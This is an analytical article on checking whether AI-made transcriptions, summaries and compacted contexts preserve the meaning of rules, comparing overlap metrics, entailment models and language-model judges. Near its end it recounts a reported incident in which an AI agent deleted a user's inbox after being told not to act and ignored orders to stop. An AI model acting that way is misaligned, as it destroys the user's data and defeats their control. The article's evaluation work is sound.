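Here O is the running rule, and A is the version with "any file" in place of "a file". Two candidates both make this change and one more. The first also changes "unless" to "if", and the second changes the final "deletion" to "removal". Counting single words, the first candidate adds "any" and "if", but only "any" is in A, so F_add is 2/3. It keeps none of the remaining words that A keeps, so F_keep is 0. It deletes "a" and "unless", but A deletes only "a", so P_del is 1/2. The score is (2/3 + 0 + 1/2) / 3, or 0.39. The second candidate gets the same score, with "removal" in place of "if" and "deletion" in place of "unless" in the calculation, even though the first candidate reverses the rule and the second changes nothing that matters.

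The Excision Score improves on SARI and BLEU at the job it was designed for. Gruzinov and colleagues had nine language models repair 984 faulty programs, three times each, and measured how well several scores correlated with whether the repaired programs passed their tests. The correlation was 0.643 for the Excision Score, 0.572 for SARI and about 0.51 for BLEU. Adding a long shared passage to every text lowered BLEU's correlation to about 0.45 but didn't change the Excision Score's. On a second set of programs, with larger edits, the differences between the scores were not significant.

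A correlation of 0.643 can help rank systems over thousands of attempts, but it is too weak to certify that a single rule kept its meaning. Computing the score also requires a trusted revision, which someone checking a new transcription usually doesn't have, and anyone who does have one could use it instead.

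## Checking with entailment models and language-model judges

In Baral's test, two-way entailment was far more sensitive to reversed rules than any embedding, and the language-model judge also did much better than the embeddings. A third approach asks the same questions about both texts and compares the answers. All three depend on a model that can misread the source, so anyone relying on them needs to know which misreadings are likely.

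### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes a premise, which it treats as true, followed by a hypothesis. It gives a probability for each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral (the premise doesn't settle the matter). Checking a transcription takes two runs, one with the source as the premise and one with the transcription.

Suppose the rule in the running example loses its exception and becomes "The agent must not delete a file." With this transcription as the premise, the correct label is entailment. With the source as the premise, the correct label is neutral, because the source doesn't forbid approved deletions. A program that ran only the first comparison would pass this transcription.

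The table shows the correct results for this rewrite and four others.

| Rewrite | Source entails rewrite | Rewrite entails source | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception dropped | no | yes | strengthening |
| "a file" becomes "a temporary file" | yes | no | weakening |
| "must not" becomes "need not" | yes | no | weakening |
| "unless" becomes "if" | no | no | some of each |
| "a file" becomes "any file" | yes | yes | none |

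For a prohibition, the direction in which entailment fails shows whether the rule became stricter or looser, and for a permission the directions are reversed. "The agent may delete a file" entails "The agent may delete a file if the user has approved the deletion", so if a transcription drops the approval condition, only the test from source to transcription catches the loss. Baral calls a failure in that direction a hallucination and a failure in the other an omission. Those names suit statements of fact, but they classify a dropped exception as a hallucination even though the transcription has omitted words.

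The first row of the table also depends on the strict reading of "unless". On the everyday reading, the source allows approved deletions, so the shortened rule contradicts it and neither rule entails the other. The label doesn't show which reading the model used. Stating the permission explicitly in the source before the check removes this ambiguity.

The lower of the two probabilities should determine the result, as in Baral's test. If they are 0.97 and 0.05, their mean of 0.51 would be misleading. The same two runs can compare a back-translation with its source.

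### Splitting longer texts

Many entailment models can take only short inputs. SummaC (Laban et al., 2022) therefore compares sentences from the source with sentences from the summary. One version averages the results, and another learns how to combine them.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used a similar procedure for documents thousands of words long. For each of the m sentences t in the summary, a program finds the source sentences with the most similar embeddings and adds their neighbors as context. It scores t against each of these passages d, keeps the highest score, and averages over the summary:

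score = (1/m) × Σ max E(d, t)

E is the score from the entailment model or another metric. As with overlap scores, an average can hide one inverted rule among many, so a certificate should depend on the lowest score. Keeping the highest score also causes trouble, because one supporting passage is then enough. For example, the source may state a rule and put its exception in a separate sentence, "This rule does not apply when the user has approved the deletion." A transcription that omits the exception still matches the rule perfectly, and the passage that supports it may not include the exception. Each rule should therefore stay together with its exceptions when the text is split. A second pass should start from the source rules, since a rule missing from the transcription has no sentence there to score.

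Mujahid and colleagues also tested six metrics for false alarms by rewriting summaries in seven ways that should have kept the meaning. Logically equivalent negations caused the most consistent problems. UniEval, a question-based metric, failed on them in all three collections. MiniCheck, a classifier that was otherwise very stable, also handled them poorly, especially in summaries of human rights judgments. Scores from both versions of SummaC shifted moderately. An equivalent rewording of the running rule would be "The agent may delete a file only if the user has approved the deletion", which is a good transcription. GPT-4o wrote the test edits, so a few may have changed the meaning.

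### Shared words and legal exceptions

Entailment did well in Chen and Eger's *MENLI*, but entailment models can also wrongly predict entailment when two sentences share words. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues published HANS, a test set aimed at three shortcuts. A model might predict entailment because all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, because they appear there as an unbroken run, or because they form a complete grammatical part of it. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gives an example in the style of HANS. "The judge and the president advised the scientist" does not entail "The scientist advised the judge", although every word of the second sentence is in the first.

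*UNMASK* (2026) repeated the test with BERT. The model got 84.6% of ordinary entailment pairs right but only 52.4% of HANS pairs, where guessing gives about 50%. It got 9.5% right on the pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer. Training designed to remove such shortcuts raised this to 54%, but results varied widely between runs.

Dropping the exception creates this kind of pair. "The agent must not delete a file" is an unbroken run of words from the source, so a model with the flaw HANS tests for would wrongly predict that the source entails it. The rewrite does entail the source, so the two-way check would then pass.

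BERT dates from 2018, and it is less clear how much shared words still affect the verdicts of current large models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that shared words still distort the vectors inside newer models. Embedding models separated paraphrases from edited sentences almost perfectly when the edit replaced a name, but did poorly when it changed an attribute or who did what to whom. These results don't measure entailment verdicts.

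Some of the best recent evidence on legal entailment comes from COLIEE, a yearly competition. In one task, systems receive articles of the Japanese Civil Code and must decide whether a statement from the bar exam follows from them. The system described in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) won the 2026 round with 79 correct answers out of 82. It combined votes from several language models, which individually scored 80% to 85% on earlier exams.

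Most of the prompts told the models to check exceptions, and several also mentioned negations and quantifiers, yet all three remaining errors involved exceptions or quantifiers. In two, most of the models read an exception beginning with "provided that" as if it cancelled the main rule. In the third, all nine models in the core group missed the difference between "all" and "any" and voted for the wrong answer. The models all came out before mid-July 2025, so newer ones may do better. At the same error rate, a specification of 50 equally difficult rules would get about two wrong verdicts.

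### Question-answering checks

A question-answering check generates questions, answers them from both texts, and reports the share of answers that match. Malin and colleagues describe four versions: FEQA, QAGS, Q² and QuestEval. All four need one model to write good questions and another to answer them correctly.

Questions generated from the transcription can miss an exception that the transcription omits. If the transcription is "The agent must not delete a file", a program might generate the questions "Who must not delete a file?" and "What must the agent not delete?" The source and the transcription give the same answers, so the score is perfect. A question generated from the source, such as "What allows the agent to delete a file?", would reveal the missing exception.

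The question "Whose approval matters?" doesn't detect the inverted rule, because the answer is "the user's" for both versions. A better question describes a case and asks for a verdict: "The user has not approved the deletion. Does this rule forbid it?" The answer is yes under the source and no under the "if" version. Questions like this come close to testing the definition of preserved meaning, but a rule with n independent yes-or-no conditions has 2ⁿ cases to check, which is 1,024 for ten conditions.

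Models may also answer without using the text. In *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues (2024) deleted the passage that supported an answer, and BERT-generation models still gave the old answer about half the time. Extra training cut this to about 6%, but the models still did poorly on passages edited to say the opposite. In a question-answering check, a model that answered from memory would give the same answer for the original and rewritten rules, and the check would count this as a match.

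Newer judges have a related problem in that they can override the reference they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges with reference answers that were deliberately wrong. One reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the judge rejected an answer that agreed with it because the enemy is really Shere Khan. Across the tests, accuracy fell by up to 48 points. Safety specifications often contain unusual limits, and a judge that makes this error might prefer a transcription that "corrects" one.

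### Direct verdicts, error lists and claim-by-claim scoring

The simplest language-model judge gives a direct verdict. *Play Favorites* (2025) includes a typical prompt, which has the judge write an explanation and then pick one of five answers, from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful". "Most is faithful" can be a reasonable grade for a news summary, but a rewritten rule that replaces "unless" with "if" could get the same grade. For rules, it is better to ask the judge whether the original and the rewrite lead to different outcomes in any case, and to require an example, which a person can check quickly.

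Other judges list errors before giving a score. The prompt in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) lists nine error categories, including wrong entities, wrong predicates and wrong circumstances. None is specific to modality, quantifiers or exceptions. The judge also has to decide whether a statement agrees with the source, but has no instruction to look for missing content.

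A judge's list of errors doesn't necessarily determine its score, either. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, added a made-up error to judges' lists, covering the whole text and rated as severe as possible, and had the judges produce the score again. On a set of news summaries rated for factual consistency, the score stayed the same in 49% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, though some of those texts may already have had the lowest score. A fixed rule avoids the problem by failing any transcription with a confirmed error that changes a verdict, whatever overall score the judge gives.

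Claim-by-claim scoring splits the transcription into small statements and checks each one. *SciLens* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, accepts a claim only if the evidence entails every central part of it. It applies a strict standard to claims with words like "all" and "only", because a single counterexample refutes them. RAGAS, a standard program for checking answers against reference material, reports the share of statements that the material supports. Like any average, that share can hide one unsupported statement among many supported ones.

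Splitting a rule into separate claims can change its meaning, so the smallest safe unit to check is a rule with all its conditions. For example, extracting "The agent must not delete a file" from the running example leaves out the rule's exception. A judge that checks this claim alone should reject it, even if the full transcription is perfect.

### RAGAS and a change of judge

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a small November 2026 pilot that tested both RAGAS and the choice of judge. Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered three-part questions from material that often covered only some of the parts. A model responded well if it answered those parts and admitted that it couldn't answer the rest.

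RAGAS scored all 20 responses in one hand-labelled sample below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged clean. It counted advice, simple arithmetic and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. If any score below 1 counts as a fail, RAGAS failed every response and so matched the hand labels on only 15 of the 20. No other cutoff separated the clean responses from the rest. A judge with a prompt written for the task matched 19. Mohammadi doesn't consider this a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its material, and here the right response often had to say that the material lacked the information.

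Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For RAGAS both are 0.75, so kappa is 0.

Mohammadi then scored the main set of responses with two judges. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Claude Haiku handled 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 44%. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the figures were 30% and 32%, so Claude Haiku's lead disappeared. The first judge may have favored its own model's answers or been more lenient in general, and the data can't separate these two explanations.

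The errors most relevant to rules were overstatements. Where the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, a model's answer was a flat no. Where it mentioned "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract", a model's answer said that explicit consent was required. The judge's prompt counted such changes as errors, but the Haiku judge missed three of them in the pilot, which had only 30 parts, labelled by one person. Mohammadi also wrongly flagged three close paraphrases, so this distinction is hard for people too.

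### Judges on negations, exceptions and missing text

Overall agreement can hide how badly a judge does on rare errors. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compared two judges with human annotations of sentences generated from structured data. On the output of T5-Large, an older model whose mistakes usually garbled the whole text, each judge found 11 of 14 unfaithful sentences, with kappas of 0.56 and 0.75. On the more fluent output of Nemotron-3-Ultra, one judge found one of the nine unfaithful sentences that people had found and the other found none, with kappas of 0.07 and −0.03. A transcription by a current model is much more like the Nemotron output.

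Model judges and people also still disagree about negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each negation covered the entire question, as intended. Its verdicts matched people's on 77% of 240 examples. It was especially strict about "never", which appeared in 84% of the questions it rejected for failing this test.

Dropped text is harder to notice than wrong text. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors in some chains of reasoning and deleted steps from others. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most planted errors, partly because it flagged chains readily, including 29.6% of the untouched ones. When only a few steps were deleted, its completeness ratings had almost no relation to how much was missing.

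*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a related task, in which models listed every rule of a written safety policy that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5 got the complete list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or added conditions. Most models' errors in the second group involved exceptions, and a common one was to apply an exception because a single phrase matched. When GPT-5.5 judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already gathered, its score on the second group rose to 51.5%. Comparing two rules is easier than applying 29 to a conversation, but the result is a good reason to give a judge one complete rule at a time.

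The clearest measurement for "must" and "may" is still Baral's finding that the judge penalized a lost duty much more than an added one. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that obligation words such as "must" made every tested model more likely to classify a sentence as a duty, which suggests that models also rely on the words themselves. That could help a judge notice a missing "must", but not a change to a duty that the source expresses in other words.

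Rewording that preserves meaning can also flip a verdict. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), DeepSeek labeled an agent's behavior safe in all three runs, but labeled the same behavior unsafe after a rewrite that only moved the policy's exception to the front.

### Low cost and rapid improvement

Despite these failures, a judge can check for many kinds of change at once and explain what it found, in almost any subject. Judges are also cheap. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists 21 that cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. At 500 input tokens per comparison, checking 50 rules costs at most 13 cents, plus output.

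Language-model judges are improving quickly. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, GPT-4o from 2024 had a kappa of 0.31 and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 had 0.88. But results don't transfer well between tasks. On MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, the best of the 21 judges had a kappa of only 0.51, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th there but 20th on JudgeBench. For answers about statutes, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. That is good enough to decide which answers a person should read first, but the judge still disagreed with the graders on about one answer in nine.

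### When the judge shares the writer's errors

A language model often writes the transcription that another model judges. The rate of false certificates is then:

P(writer makes an error) × P(judge passes it, given that the writer made it)

Suppose the writer gets 2 rules in 100 wrong. If the judge misses 10% of errors at random, it wrongly certifies an average of 0.2 rules per 100. If it shares half of the writer's misreadings and misses 10% of the other errors, it wrongly certifies 1.1. A test with template-made errors could miss this increase, because the writer tends to make different errors.

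*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that judges favor models similar to themselves. A better judge may therefore miss fewer errors overall but still share more of a good writer's mistakes.

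Adding judges helps less than it seems to. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model, so extra votes added almost nothing. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent either, but it can still help. In the COLIEE work of Alshehri and colleagues, voting across families reached 91.9% on earlier exams, against 87.2% for the best group of prompts to a single model. Voting corrected 73% of quantifier errors but only 40% of the cases in which a model overlooked a negation.

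Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports very high agreement among four judges from OpenAI and Google on answers about images (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.867, where 1 is perfect). In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The vendor of one specialized judge had warned that it might read scope and negation too literally. Language-model judges told to watch for both still repeated nearly all of the specialized judge's confident errors. Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of this.

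### What a pass or a fail can decide

A fail is usually more useful than a pass because it points to a specific rule, and a person can confirm or dismiss the fail. How useful a pass is depends on the check.

| Check | What it can decide | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-way entailment | Whether to look for a change in one direction | Any change in the other direction |
| Two-way entailment on complete rules | Which rules to read first, and whether a prohibition seems stronger or weaker | Deleted clauses in near-copies, and "all" against "any" |
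| Questions about specific cases | That two rules differ, once a person confirms one differing verdict | Every case that nobody asked about |
| Language-model judge | Where to look for changes that nobody anticipated | Rare errors in fluent text, and misreadings it shares with the writer |

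## Checking a summary of a document

A summary has to leave things out, which makes it harder to check than a restatement of a single rule. The source should entail the summary, but the summary won't entail the source, so a two-way entailment check fails good summaries along with bad ones. A checker needs to establish separately that the summary's statements are true to the source and that nothing necessary is missing. Lin designed ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, to measure what a summary covers, but many people now read it as evidence of accuracy.

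### How a coverage score became evidence of accuracy

The human judges in Lin's tests graded how much a summary covered, not whether its statements were true. *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016) says the score was widely adopted because it correlated highly with such grades. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) says that by 2010 the field expected papers on summarisation to report it. Researchers still disagreed about which version to use. *Query-Focused Extractive Summarization for Sentiment Explanation* (2025) lists four conflicting recommendations, then picks the version whose scores varied most on its own data, on the assumption that high variation means the score is responding to quality.

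Recent papers often treat similarity to a reference text as evidence of more than coverage. *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning* (2026) describes ROUGE as measuring the difference between "generated and accurate content". *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) uses similarity to a reference text as a proxy for hallucination. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) describes a system that writes survey papers. It concludes that the system's surveys contain no extraneous or off-topic material because they have about the same ROUGE precision as a rival system's, despite being longer.

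Equal precision shows only that the same share of each summary's words matched the reference summary. Invented content often lowers precision because it uses words that the reference lacks, but true content that the reference's writer left out lowers it too. A false statement made from the reference's own words doesn't lower it.

### Overlap with a reference and overlap with the source

Some checks compute ROUGE against the source document instead of a human-written reference summary. The two comparisons can give very different scores, and neither reliably detects a lost qualifier. Suppose an article on a drug trial contains this sentence:

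> The drug reduced joint pain in some patients with rheumatoid arthritis.

A summary copies a document's sentence about an arthritis drug but leaves out "some", so the drug now seems to work for patients in general. An editor's reference summary reads "Arthritis drug helps certain patients, trial finds."

| Summary sentence | Precision against the source | ROUGE-1 against the source sentence | ROUGE-1 against the reference |
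|---|---|---|---|
| "in some patients" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| "in patients" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The deletion does not lower precision, but precision is the natural choice when the source is a whole article, because even a perfect summary contains only a small fraction of the article's words. The wrong version scores slightly higher than the right one against the reference, because both share three words with it ("drug", "patients" and "arthritis") and the wrong version is one word shorter.

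### What human annotators found

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had three experts and five crowd workers rate summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. One of the four ratings was consistency, meaning that the source entails every statement in the summary. The study ranked the systems by average rating and by automatic score, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With 11 reference summaries per article, the correlation with consistency was 0.53 for ROUGE-1, 0.71 for ROUGE-3 and 0.15 for ROUGE-L.

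Density, a simple measure of copying, had a correlation of 0.65 without using any reference, nearly as high as ROUGE-3's 0.71. It is the average length of the copied passage that each summary word belongs to. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the correlations were high because most of the systems did little rewording. If copied sentences are usually accurate, a score that favors long matches will favor accurate systems. The high correlation therefore gives little reason to trust such a score on a near-copy that has lost one important word.

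Two of the systems scored the same on coverage but very differently on accuracy. LEAD-3, which returns the first three sentences of an article, had a ROUGE-1 of 0.399 and a consistency rating of 4.98 out of 5. Improve-abs, which wrote new sentences, had the same ROUGE-1 but a consistency rating of 3.27. The human-written references were rated only 4.47 for consistency, partly because many contained links and teasers for other articles.

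The choice of human raters also mattered. The crowd workers' ratings barely correlated with the experts', and the experts agreed well with one another only after a second round in which they could see each other's scores. A claim that a metric was "validated against human judgment" can therefore mean very little unless the reader knows who the judges were.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, looked at individual errors. Three annotators read every sentence of 2,250 news summaries and sorted the errors into categories, such as a wrong entity, a wrong circumstance (which includes modality) or a statement with no basis in the article. At least one error turned up in 60% of the summaries, all from systems that are now old. Since a score can look good merely by telling weak systems from strong ones, Pagnoni and colleagues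 removed differences between systems and datasets before calculating these correlations with the annotators' judgments:

| Score | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | source article | 0.27 |
| FactCC (entailment) | source article | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-1 | reference summary | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | reference summary | 0.13 |
| BLEU | reference summary | 0.10 |
| FEQA (question answering) | source article | 0.00 |

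None of these is strong enough to certify a summary. ROUGE-L was best at detecting statements with no basis in the article, which tend to bring in new words. It failed on wrong predicates, entities and circumstances, the categories closest to a changed rule. The annotators also judged only what each summary stated, so a summary that left out a vital exception would count as free of errors if its sentences were all true.

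A third benchmark, *TRUE* by Honovich and colleagues (2022), is a common citation for the view that word overlap can't reliably measure factual consistency.

ROUGE is better at comparing summarization systems than at judging single summaries. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) reports a correlation between ROUGE-1 and human evaluation of 0.78 across systems but 0.40 across individual summaries. Even for comparing systems, ROUGE works mainly when their scores are far apart. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), Deutsch, Dror and Roth measured the correlation with human judgment for pairs of systems with the small differences in ROUGE that papers usually report. Their best estimate was close to zero.

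The problem has become worse because summaries are better written. *References Matter* (2025) found that automatic scores generally correlated less with human ratings on summaries by language models than on the older SummEval summaries. Evaluation methods are gradually changing. *Summarizing Speech* (2025) reports that language-model judges had become the second most used evaluation method in research on summarising speech by 2025. Malin and colleagues conclude that language-model evaluators commonly correlate best with human judgments of faithfulness.

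### When ROUGE supplies the answer key

ROUGE can also make other checks look more or less accurate than they are. Hallucination detectors are programs that predict whether a model's answer is wrong. Researchers who build them need answers already marked right or wrong, and a common shortcut is to mark an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this shortcut on short factual questions rather than summaries.

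Two examples from the paper show how the shortcut fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model gave a correct 12-word sentence ending in "1813". The reference was just "1813", so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15, too low for the answer to pass. Asked how long a television season was, the model answered "23 episodes", but the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.50 and the wrong answer passes.

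Three people labelled 200 answers, and the paper compared their verdicts with those of ROUGE and of GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Only about 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong were actually wrong. The error rates in this sample don't apply to ordinary use, because the sample was chosen to include cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. It must also have included cases where they agreed, although an appendix states otherwise, because the two recalls add up to 1.914. They would add up to 1 if exactly one method had flagged each wrong answer.

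Some detectors' scores depended heavily on which labels were used as the answer key. One detector that relied on perplexity (how low a probability the model assigned to its own words) had an AUROC of 0.852 on one set of Mistral answers with ROUGE labels, and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure, but the drop is 31% relative to the starting value. The same detector's average AUROC hardly changed for Llama answers.

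Length explains much of the effect. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the 0.3 mark whether or not they were correct, so a "detector" that only measured length scored 0.934 on the same Mistral answers with ROUGE labels, but 0.634 with the judge's labels. Anyone relying on a published accuracy figure for a checking program should find out how the answers were labeled.

The shortcut's main problem seems to be its fixed cutoff. The paper compared how well five scores ranked answers against the judge's labels, without fixing a cutoff. ROUGE did better than BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval for both models when they answered without worked examples.

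### A stress test on long documents

Checks that compare a summary with its source have no reference summary to mislead them, but harmless rewording can change their scores. In their test of six such checks, Mujahid and colleagues used summaries of science-fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o altered each summary in seven ways. It paraphrased the text, simplified the sentences, swapped in synonyms, used a smaller vocabulary, shortened the text, inserted an unrelated sentence from the source, or added negations that were meant to be logically equivalent. These are some of the average scores for the human rights judgments:

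| Check | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

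Five of the six scores rose when GPT-4o pasted in an irrelevant sentence from the source, so copying can raise even scores meant to measure meaning. Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore by about a quarter and SummaC-Conv by about a third. A pass mark set for one kind of document is also hard to apply to another. The original summaries' average MiniCheck score was 0.84 for legal judgments but 0.32 for computer science papers.

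The amount of surrounding text also affects the score. AlignScore's average for the unaltered legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when each source sentence came with two neighboring sentences on either side instead of none. A team could therefore change whether a summary reaches a pass mark by adjusting only the amount of surrounding text.

The large drops in the last column may be partly correct, though they look like the clearest failure of MiniCheck and UniEval. When Mujahid and colleagues ran an entailment model over the altered summaries, it labelled 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most 5.2% for any other change. They argue that the meaning of the whole summary may survive even when single sentences appear to contradict it. Their example doesn't support this. The original says that the type of model "primarily depends on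 the nature of the physical problem", and the supposedly equivalent version says that it does not. If many of the negated summaries are like this one, MiniCheck and UniEval were right to lower their scores, and the checks whose scores hardly moved failed. Nobody has checked the negated summaries by hand, so we can't tell from this test which checks handle negation well.

Some of the other changes weren't entirely harmless either. In one legal summary, a minister relied on a draft ministerial decision that followed a board's proposal, but the simplified version attributed the draft to the board. GPT-4o was also told not to omit anything, but its shortened version of a story summary left out several details. The entailment model couldn't have detected these omissions because it only checked whether the original contradicted each new sentence.

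### Claims that become broader

A summary can contain no invented facts and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They counted a conclusion as broader if it changed in any of three ways:

- A statement about a specific or quantified group became a generic one, such as "parental warmth is protective".
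- A result in the past tense moved into the present, so that it no longer described only the people in the study.
- A description became a recommendation.

For 100 medical abstracts, the newer models in the study broadened or narrowed the conclusions at these rates:

| Model | Broadened, simple request | Broadened, told to avoid inaccuracies | Narrowed, simple request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% | 2% |
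| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% | 3% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% | 3% |

The percentages understate the problem because 20 of the abstracts already had a broad conclusion. Only 80 could be broadened, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of them. These errors mostly go in one direction, so they don't cancel out over many summaries. An instruction to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse for every model in the table that received it, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

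Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles by experts writing for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). This is a ratio of odds, not rates, so if 20% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, for example, about 55% of the models' would.

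The test is strict about tense. It counts changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" as broadening the claim, though many readers would accept the change. Other changes are clearly serious. One abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option. All ten models date from before April 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

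Summaries may be overbroad because models read unquantified statements too broadly. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models interpreted such statements differently from scientists, and suggests that this may lead to overbroad summaries. Summarizing from an abstract may add to the problem, because the abstract may already have dropped some of the paper's hedges. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a language model usually read a paper's main result as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section.

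Broadening a rule weakens a specification if the rule is a permission but strengthens it if the rule is a prohibition. Generic wording is especially hard to check because it leaves unclear how many cases it covers. "Agents ask before deleting files" could describe a strict duty or a usual habit, so two careful readers, or two entailment models, could disagree about whether it matches the source.

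### How to check a summary

The safest way to check a summary is to take each claim together with its conditions and find the passage in the source that supports it. The checker should also read the text around that passage, since an exception may be several sentences away.

A reviewer should first check each claim's qualifiers and quantities, including "some", "only", "may", "unless", numbers, dates, and the group or period the claim covers. These are short and easy to drop, and dropping one often changes the meaning. Simple word matching is useful here if it produces a list instead of a score. A program can list every number and qualifier in the source passage that is missing from the claim, and a person can decide whether each one matters.

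Finding omissions requires a separate pass that starts from the source. Before reading the summary, the checker should list what it must contain, which for a safety specification includes at least every prohibition, exception and threshold. Reading the summary first makes this harder, because fluent text gives no sign of what it leaves out. The consequences of an omission can be serious if an AI agent will later work from the summary alone.

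This is also where ROUGE is most useful. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and was designed to measure coverage. For each source rule, a program can find the summary sentence with the highest ROUGE-1 recall, then list the rules from lowest recall to highest for a person to read. The list only sets a reading order, because a faithful rewording can land near the top and a rule whose "unless" was changed to "if" can land near the bottom.

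## Checking that an AI agent's instructions survive condensation

AI agents regularly work from summaries that nobody has read. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task fills the window with messages, files and tool results. Context compaction frees space by replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. When the window is about 90% to 95% full, the software running the agent asks the model to summarise its work so far, discards the conversation, and starts a fresh context from the summary.

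The agent can recover much of what the summary leaves out. If it was writing a program, for example, the code is still on disk. But a rule the user typed once may exist only in the discarded conversation. Suppose a user begins a clean-up job with our example rule about file deletions. After compaction, the rule stays in the model's context only if the summary restates it. The next compaction works from that summary, so a rule omitted once is lost unless someone repeats it.

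### The inbox incident

Ahmed's (2026) Fortune column, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, recounts the best-known case. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a full personal inbox after trying it on a small "toy" one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting email anyway and ignored orders to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to end the program.

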